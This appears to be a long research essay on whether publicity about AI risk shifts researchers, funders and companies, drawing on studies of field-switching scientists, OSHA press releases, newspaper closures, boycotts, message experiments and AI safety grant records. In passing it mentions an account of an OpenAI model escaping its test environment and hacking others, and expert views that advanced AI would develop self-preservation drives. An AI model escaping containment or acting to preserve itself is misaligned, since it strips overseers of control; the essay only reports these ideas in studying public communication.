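Scientists will change topic for funding, but it takes a lot of money to persuade them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls in which the NIH set aside funds for a narrow subject, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He measured how close each subject was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. If scientists pass over a well-funded call on an unfamiliar subject and apply to a smaller one close to their own work, he can infer how much money they would need to make the bigger move.

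Similarity mattered much more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers (2019) explained in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, a common amount of change in the data. The NIH's common grants all award much less than that.

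The $4 million pays for research, so it is not a bribe or a loss. Myers also found that the scientists drawn to these calls may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their work moved towards the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

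For AI safety, these results suggest that grants will first attract people who already do similar work. A machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks represent information may need only a small incentive to study whether a model is deceiving its users, while a biologist would need a much larger one. The results also suggest that donors who want researchers to stay in the field must keep paying them, since they may otherwise return to their old subjects.

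Myers studied established scientists with specialised training. Public attention might convince a scientist that a subject matters, and a smaller grant would then be enough to attract them to it. Myers did not measure publicity, so his figures cannot show whether this happens.

Researchers who do move to new areas tend to produce less influential work, at least by the usual measure. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in its authors' earlier work. Across millions of papers, the further the authors had moved, the less impact their paper had. The same pattern appeared in patents and in nearly every scientific field.

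The COVID-19 pandemic was a useful test because it drew scientists into a subject they had not planned to study. Papers on COVID-19 did well overall. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, found that topics related to the disease became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals than other biomedical topics. But Hill and colleagues also found the pivot penalty among COVID-19 papers, so scientists whose earlier work was far from the subject benefited less from the boom than those whose work was already close to it.

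The pandemic showed that researchers can change direction within months when a crisis is urgent enough. It is unclear whether news coverage influenced them, because the need for the research, the funding and journal editors' interest all rose with the coverage. Most of these scientists could also use skills they already had, whereas a student who becomes worried about AI may need years of training before doing any research.

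A move that lowers a researcher's citation count can still be worthwhile. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier version of the paper objected that it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that in machine learning after 2013, when deep learning took over, researchers who kept to their earlier topics published more but had less impact. AI safety draws heavily on machine learning, so the penalty for moving into it could be smaller than the average across science.

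Students have less past work to abandon, but changing field has disadvantages for them too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that the further PhD applicants moved from their earlier discipline, the less likely they were to be admitted. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized change of discipline was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time. That difference is modest, and students who switch may differ from those who don't in ways that aren't recorded in admissions data.

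The admission penalty shrank by about three-quarters when an applicant had a recommender who published in the new discipline. Admissions committees may treat such a letter as proof of serious interest, but applicants who find a recommender in a new field may also be better prepared. If the letter itself helps, a student who became curious about AI safety through the news would benefit considerably from a fellowship with an established researcher. The number of mentors would then limit how many such students the field could take in.

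## Studies from other fields on publicity and company conduct

Companies can easily make themselves look careful, so the most useful studies rely on records of company conduct kept by someone else. Two of the best use government records of violations, one after publicity increased and the other after it fell. Protests and boycotts are more like a campaign about AI, but research on them provides weaker evidence about causes and mostly measures something other than conduct.

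### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In January 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The inspector found missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. In April OSHA fined the plant $73,275 and issued a press release, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

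Most of OSHA's regional offices rarely publicised violations in this way. That May, headquarters told every office to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. It did not tell the public about these thresholds.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares workplaces with penalties just above and just below these thresholds. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty probably has much the same safety problems as one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is more likely to get into the newspaper. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, where managers and staff were likely to see the coverage.

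Across 9,761 inspections, workplaces near a company just below the threshold averaged 2.29 violations per inspection, and those near a company just above it had 0.40 fewer. But regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson therefore divided 0.40 by 0.24, much as Eisensee and Strömberg did with disaster relief, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each press release, a fall of 73%.

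The 73% figure is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as 20%. The estimate for all workplaces within 50 km is smaller, about 30%, but more precise.

These results are hard to explain without the publicity. In a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson tested several made-up thresholds and found no effect at any of them. Before 2009, when only two regions used the $40,000 rule, crossing $40,000 made a difference only in those regions. The draft also found about half as many inspections triggered by serious accidents near companies just above the threshold as near those just below it. That estimate is rough because such accidents are rare, but it suggests that employers made workplaces safer and did not merely get better at passing inspections.

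Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He based the comparison on earlier research, described in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), in which an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48%. According to Johnson's 2022 slides on the study, a press release improved each workplace within 50 km by about 75% as much as an inspection would have, but it reached many workplaces. The 2017 draft estimated 40 or more inspections because it counted only workplaces within 5 km. The comparison also favors publicity because employers had little else to fear from OSHA. Federal and state inspectors visited less than 1% of workplaces a year, and the average penalty was about $4,600.

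The effect depended on who could use the information. A press release reduced violations within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common, but Johnson found no effect where they were rare. He concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers. The estimate for counties with few unions is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about one violation, so publicity may have reduced violations there too. Customers could also use the information. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

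Managers may also have learned from the press releases which rules OSHA was enforcing, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the releases described, but those violations and all others fell by the same amount, 0.22 per inspection. The publicised kinds fell more in percentage terms, by about 25% compared with about 15% for the rest, because they were less common to begin with.

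News coverage of the press releases also seems to have mattered. Newspapers that served a small area were more likely to report on a release. In places with such a newspaper, each release prevented 1.29 violations per inspection, compared with 0.42 elsewhere.

There is much less evidence about the companies that OSHA named. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but the difference was no longer statistically clear once Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. The best-supported result is that other employers became more careful because they did not want to be named next.

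### What happened when local newspapers closed

If publicity restrains companies, they should break more rules when fewer reporters are around to notice. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) tested this in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, using 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. They used records of 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, belonging to 1,383 publicly traded companies. The violations ranged from unsafe workplaces and pollution to defrauding the government.

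The closures affected 1,357 of the facilities. Heese and colleagues tracked each one for three years before and three years after the closure, and compared the change with that at facilities in the same state whose county had not lost a newspaper. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The average closure added about $1.2 million in penalties over three years across about 41 facilities.

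The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact percentages. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so most had none in any given year. To include the zeros, Heese and colleagues added one to each count and each penalty before taking logarithms, which makes the results hard to interpret as ordinary percentages.

A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to break rules. But the increase in violations came mainly from large companies and those that local newspapers had covered most, and a weak economy would not obviously affect them more than other companies in the same county. The increase also came mainly from counties with only one newspaper. Heese and colleagues then looked at closures caused by the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, and violations rose after those too. With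 only 33 closures, a few unusual towns could still have influenced the results.

The records include only the violations that federal agencies detected. Reporters sometimes alert officials to wrongdoing, so agencies may miss more of it after a newspaper closes, and the true increase may be larger than the recorded one.

Local newspapers watch companies continuously, whereas public attention to AI has come in waves. These results are therefore better evidence for the value of journalists who follow AI companies for years than for that of a few months of alarming headlines. Even steady coverage does not always change company conduct. Heese and colleagues cite research by Core and others, who found that companies did not change executives' pay in response to press coverage.

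### Protests, share prices and boycotts

Campaigners usually have no inspection report to publicise, so they have to make news themselves. Investors seem to react to protests. Share prices are available for 342 protests against publicly traded American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around each protest, the target's shares returned on average about 1% less than their usual relationship with the market would predict. Leaving out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a takeover or a lawsuit, reduces the average shortfall to 0.4% on one measure but leaves it near 1% on another.

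Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *Times* was associated with a further loss of 0.1 percentage points, and the typical article had eight paragraphs. Allowing for differences between the companies, returns were four to six percentage points lower after protests about workers or consumers than after protests about other subjects. The number of protesters made no clear difference, nor did an accompanying boycott. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds about them.

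Editors probably give more space to protests that look likely to hurt a company, so the longer coverage may not have caused the larger losses. All of these protests appeared in the *Times*, so there is no comparison with protests the newspaper ignored. A lower share price gives executives a reason to change the company's conduct but does not show that they did.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study why some companies conceded and others did not. He found that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted considerable media attention, especially if the company's sales or reputation had already been falling. This suggests that publicity works best on companies already in trouble.

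Of these studies, King's bears most directly on whether attention makes companies yield, but its causal evidence is weaker than Johnson's because no threshold or accident determined which boycotts got coverage. Journalists may have preferred boycotts with a convincing grievance, and such a grievance could win a concession without coverage. King later wondered whether boycotts were losing their force. In 2017, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that with so many companies under attack, a target might do better to "wait it out".

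A boycott can also reduce a company's political support. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research in which boycotts led politicians to refund a larger share of the target's campaign contributions. That could matter to AI companies trying to influence legislation, even if no customers leave.

### Telling image repair from changed conduct

Companies can respond to publicity by talking about something else, which is the main reason to doubt that it makes them more careful. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted "prosocial claims", which are press releases that associate the company with a good cause such as disaster relief, education or environmental protection.

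The average boycotted company issued 2.42 of these press releases in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. McDonnell and King paired each company with another of similar size and reputation that had been making about as many claims. The number fell slightly in the comparison group, so a general trend toward good works does not explain the rise. Boycotted companies did not issue more press releases on other subjects.

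None of the press releases companies issued after a boycott mentioned it. McDonnell and King argue that companies deliberately avoid the subject because even a denial would draw attention to the accusation. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of claims by 12%. Companies in the top third of *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies made claims at a 30% higher rate than those in the middle third.

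The companies may still have been sincere, and the boycotts may still have worked. A company can advertise its charity work while also changing the practice that activists object to, and McDonnell and King did not measure whether the companies did so. The press releases were no more likely than before to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. But the companies issued more releases, so they may have given more in total or just publicised gifts they would have made anyway.

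The same publicity can therefore produce both concessions and distractions, and a count of company announcements would mix the two. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company released a model before it had finished testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The company could respond in several ways.

| Response | Does it change how the company tests or releases models? | Can outsiders check? | What it is |
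|---|---|---|---|
| Says that safety is its highest priority | No | No | Image repair |
| Gives $20 million to computer science teaching | No | Yes | Image repair |
| Promises to finish testing before every release | Not yet | Yes, at the next release | A claim that may become conduct |
| Holds back its next model for six weeks until outside testers finish | Yes | Yes | Changed conduct |

A company has changed its conduct, rather than just repaired its image, if it changed the practice that people criticised. Cost alone does not distinguish the two, since the $20 million gift might cost more than the delay. Records kept by someone outside the company also help. Johnson relied on records from inspectors, and Heese and colleagues on records from federal agencies, whereas McDonnell and King deliberately studied what companies wrote about themselves.

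Changed conduct should also last after the news coverage ends. In Johnson's study, nearby workplaces still had fewer violations two to three years after the penalty. An AI company has changed very little if it delays one model during the coverage and then rushes out the next two.

Even a six-week delay might have had another cause, such as a shortage of computing power. Researchers could check whether companies that escaped criticism delayed their models too, but Johnson found that publicity about one employer changed the behaviour of others in the same sector. If a scandal at one AI company also makes its rivals more careful, this comparison will understate the effect of the publicity. There are too few frontier AI companies to find a group that the scandal did not affect.

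Counts of reported problems can mislead in a similar way. A company under scrutiny may look harder for dangerous behaviour in its models and disclose more of what it finds, which would raise its incident count even though it had become more careful.

### The conditions for effective publicity at AI companies

OSHA's press releases named a company, described specific violations of legal rules, and reached workers and customers who could punish it. Johnson could test the importance of workers' power and local news coverage, but nobody in these studies varied the other conditions one at a time, so how much each one matters is uncertain. Other campaigns fit the pattern reasonably well. In the 1990s and early 2000s, widespread protest against American companies worked better when the target was highly visible and the protest came with government support or heavy media scrutiny.

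Frontier AI companies are easy to name because there are only a few of them, and journalists already follow them closely. That coverage may make protests against them less effective, since protests did less damage to the share prices of companies that had recently been in the news a lot.

Specific violations are harder to find in AI. If a company released a model before finishing its tests, reporters would have a definite act to describe, but they have none when the concern is that some future system will escape human control. Publicity about extinction can make the whole industry look reckless without identifying what any one company should fix.

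AI companies often write the safety standards they are judged by. If a company violates its own safety framework, outsiders can say that it broke a promise, which is more damaging than saying that it should have done better. But a company can make its framework vague or revise it before a difficult release. It has less room to do so where the law requires it to publish and follow a framework, because a breach is then a legal violation, much as a missing guardrail is. Outsiders would still need to find out about the breach, and testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is much harder than checking for a guardrail.

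Among the people who could act, employees look the most promising. Johnson's results suggest that publicity works when workers have bargaining power, and skilled AI researchers have a lot of it even without a union because rival companies want to hire them. But unlike the workers in Johnson's study, AI researchers are not the main people at risk from what their employer does. Many also own part of the company and would lose money if it fell behind.

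Customers have less reason to act. They can switch to another company's model fairly easily, but a business that uses AI to write software gets the whole benefit of a better model and bears only a tiny share of any catastrophic risk. Customers are more likely to leave over a danger to themselves, such as a leak of their data. Investors face a similar conflict, since a delay that makes the world safer may make their shares less valuable. Regulators can make publicity more powerful when they have the authority to inspect and punish companies, as OSHA did, but that authority varies from country to country.

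The cost of complying also differs. An employer can put up a guardrail or replace a cord cheaply, but holding back a frontier model for months is expensive, and under Baron and Diermeier's model, companies should rarely make such expensive concessions.

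## Experiments and interviews on messages about AI risk

Random assignment removes the common-cause problem. If researchers show a frightening article about AI to a randomly chosen half of a group, the same AI models exist for both halves, so any later difference between them comes from the article or from chance. Several teams have run such experiments, but most measured what participants believed afterwards, and few asked them to do anything.

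### Whether extinction stories crowd out other harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

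The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

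A large distraction effect on individual readers therefore looks unlikely, at least after five headlines. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, even though the existential ones include catastrophe for all of humanity, so they may not have taken the scale very literally.

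*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post written from the extinction-risk side, goes too far in concluding from this study that the distraction claim is simply untrue. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories, and Hilgartner and Bosk's theory of competition applies to newspapers and parliaments as much as to people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how extinction stories affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. A donor with a fixed budget who funds research on loss of control may well make one fewer grant for research on bias.

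### Why warnings of extinction may not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings have a more basic problem, which is that most people do not act on them. They give three psychological reasons:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own mortality play down the message and cling harder to what they already believe.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling. Something that doubles every six months is 1,024 times as large after five years, but a person who expects the same increase every six months would guess 11 times. To that person, a scenario of runaway AI progress sounds like fantasy.
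- **Lack of personal reference points.** People engage most with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI. They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion and policy. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of a familiar example, which a serious AI accident could supply.

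Their message test is more direct evidence. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test had 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

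Participants in this test did not have to sign anything or contact anyone. Forced choices also produce only a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all of them would move people to act. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average. Focus groups also raised a doubt about the winning theme. People cared about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

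Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tried to measure something closer to action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and very little activism. In its preregistered trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults were randomly assigned to read about different AI harms and then asked how willing they were to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and jobs only 58. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so 14 probably does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Extinction was a weak message for the general public in both studies, but the results support different alternatives. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme.

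Stories about catastrophic dangers can be persuasive when they focus on a specific victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so people can find a harm compelling even if it hasn't happened.

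The order of the message may also matter, and extinction may be a bad topic to open with. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members gave continuous reactions to messages about AI. The narrative that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect.

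Some audiences respond to blunt warnings. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the book's title as a slogan that most people would probably dismiss. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers from before the talk with their answers afterward. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

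The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average estimate rose by only six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

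The study had no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The newcomers did not recoil from the message, although terror management theory predicts they would, but people put off by such a title probably did not attend.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved people already in AI safety to act, and they suggest that such people are unusual. That is a good reason to drop the message from a mass campaign, but a much weaker reason to drop it when recruiting researchers, since recruiters need to persuade only a small number of suitable people, not most of the public. In the American test, extinction also did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, many of whom are still choosing a career, though it still ranked only fourth of six.

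### What happened when researchers heard the arguments

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and discussed the researchers' objections. Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had caused them to do something new at work.

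Those are impressive figures for a single conversation, but Gates had no control group, and AI changed a good deal in the meantime. In April 2022, for example, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A researcher startled by it might have begun to think about safety anyway, then credited the interview when Gates asked. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that an hour of conversation had made no difference.

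Suppose Gates had listed 200 researchers, interviewed 100 of them chosen at random, and later asked all 200 whether they had done anything new about AI safety at work. If 15 of those interviewed and 10 of the others said yes, the interviews would account for about five of the 15. The real number could be higher or lower than five, and the follow-up can't narrow it down.

Stated interest was a poor predictor of action. None of the people who later reported doing something new had said in their interviews that they would be interested in working on AI alignment, research on making AI systems do what people intend. When Gates raised the possibility, researchers tended to want projects close to their existing interests and skills. This preference fits Myers's finding that scientists need a lot of money to move far from their earlier work, and it suggests that an alarming argument has little effect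 on a researcher who cannot see what to do next.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience or training, about a tenth of those invited, and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. One was an argument for concern by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

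Field sees this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews, but the experiment was probably too small to tell. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and a modest effect would not show up in groups that small.

The survey also asked how well these experts knew the ideas behind AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract understates their familiarity by giving 21% as the share who had heard of it. Experts could also hold similar views without knowing the term, and about half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

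Experts who knew less about AI safety ideas were less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, better publicity could win over sceptical researchers by informing them. But the correlations are weak, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

### The risk of recruiting people to a different cause

A campaign that talks about jobs or children may attract people who want something other than protection from catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry in the field that everyday concerns could draw attention away from extinction risk, and possibly keep it out of legislation.

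A petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre, while PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, drew about 300 people to its largest march, in London in February 2026. But opponents of data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, so a company can satisfy them by building somewhere else and still train the same model.

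Transformer replies that present harms can draw people into the issue, because fears about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance connect with the worry that people will lose control of AI. Its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* offers the climate movement as a precedent, since that movement made a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar spillover from laws prompted by chatbot suicides, but they admit that a campaign could stall at age restrictions.

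The reply is more convincing for regulation than for funding or careers. A law that requires testing before release applies to dangerous models whatever its supporters had in mind, but donors and researchers choose their own causes.

A message that persuades more people to join a campaign may still produce fewer supporters of work on loss of control. For example, a message about jobs might persuade 20 readers in a thousand to join, and one about extinction might persuade five. If one in ten of the jobs recruits and four in five of the extinction recruits go on to support that work, the jobs message produces two supporters and the extinction message four. If three in ten of the jobs recruits do so, the jobs message produces six. None of these message tests followed people long enough to measure those shares.

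Some evidence suggests that extinction arguments can recruit specialists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This created a supply of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. But the recruits also received salaries, so McCarthy and Zald would probably attribute most of the recruitment to the money.

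### From stated concern to action

People can agree with a warning without doing anything about it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports an earlier survey in which 59% of people agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The reason people gave most often for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. Rethink Priorities also surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, but that survey tracks attitudes and does not test messages.

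Social Change Lab found that more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of its trial. This is promising, but the figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which message, if any, led them to sign. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their 19 outcomes, but the main text of their article gives results only for beliefs. None of these experiments counted donations to AI safety or applications for jobs in the field.

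The best evidence on the gap between opinion and action comes from causes other than AI safety. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

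Persuading participants to donate was harder. In the first experiment, they could give part of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, and the conversation raised the average gift by eight pence. This is a small increase, given that participants had just spent several minutes with a persuasive and attentive advocate.

The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change people's minds, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the effects on signing were fairly similar, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting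 signatures. Still, the AI message that raises the most concern may not raise the most money.

They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Publicity about AI could therefore prompt worried people to act without making anyone more worried, and an experiment that measured only concern would not detect this. But every persuasive chatbot in the study had instructions to get a signature, whereas most news stories contain no request.

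Career changes are much harder to detect than signatures because they are rare. If one person in a thousand would apply for a job in AI safety within a year, a trial the size of Social Change Lab's would contain three or four applicants, too few to distinguish even a doubling of the rate from chance. Researchers could instead test messages on machine-learning students, who are much more likely to apply, and check later who did.

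Experiments would need to follow participants over time, because someone who retrains as a researcher has to stay convinced for years, unlike someone who signs a petition on impulse. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, and Field did not check whether changes of opinion lasted. Gates followed up after five to six months, the longest interval in any of these studies. Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect later, so immediate reactions may partly predict lasting ones. However, both answers were self-reported, and some researchers may just have wanted to be consistent.

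## Funding records for AI safety, 2015 to 2026

The best evidence on funding comes from grant records rather than experiments. The most important records are those of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

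Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (spending meant to bring people and organisations into the field), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Public attention to AI grew over the same years, but so did the abilities of AI models and the wealth of people who own shares in AI companies.

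### Why totals for the same year disagree

Comparing grant totals from different sources can easily suggest growth that never happened. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2025) estimated that all funders together gave $111.2 million in 2024, less than the $168 million Coefficient reports committing by itself. McAleese relied on published grants and credited Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) with $63.6 million. He also focused on research into risks from advanced AI, whereas Coefficient's total includes security and field-building.

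Coefficient does not publish every grant promptly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders that the donation platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists large grants missing from the public database, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Past totals also change. The 2025 figure for one Coefficient fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

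Gaps in funding records can change the apparent trend. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiles grants by funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Jacco first concluded that giving had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied missing figures. One reader thought the database lacked as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Manifund (2026) has tried to fill such gaps with its Trace database, but warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

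The table keeps figures with different scopes apart, so comparisons are safe only within a row.

| What the figures count | Amounts |
|---|---|
| Spending by groups working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence, including AI companies | $1.75 million (2014), $3.3 million (2015), $6.6 million (2016), $10.5 million (2017, forecast) |
| Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants | $46 million (2023), $63.6 million (2024) |
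| Coefficient's technical AI safety grants only | $46 million (2024), $157 million (2025) |
| Coefficient's technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026, expected) |
| Coefficient's AI fund plus its general catastrophic-risk fund, from the public database | $409 million (2025) |

From 2024 to 2025, Coefficient's giving grew by a factor of 3.4 for technical research and 2.1 for the broader portfolio. Comparing $46 million for 2024 with $409 million for 2025 would suggest ninefold growth, but those figures differ in scope. No row covers the whole period, and Coefficient's own figures start in 2024, a year after the 2023 wave of publicity.

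### Grants during the three waves of attention

The first wave fits fairly well with the claim that attention brings money. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the rise in mainstream attention to 2014. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Part of the 2016 growth came from grants by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015.

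The total overstates how much the field gained. It includes safety researchers at companies, at an estimated cost of about $300,000 each, so measured spending rose when a researcher left a nonprofit for Google DeepMind, even though the field had gained nobody. The estimate also assumes when the institute's grantees spent their money, with nothing spent in 2015, 37% in 2016 and the rest later.

The second wave is harder to reconcile with the claim. In 2023, when warnings about extinction made headlines around the world, Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants came to about $46 million, down from about $73 million in 2022. Some of its grants cover several years, so a fall in one year may mean little. But another major donor, the FTX Future Fund, had also closed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32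 million to AI safety between February and August of that year.

Publicity did not quickly replace that money. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. In 2023 its managers were so unsure of its income that they put about 40% of the grants above their quality bar on hold, according to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023).

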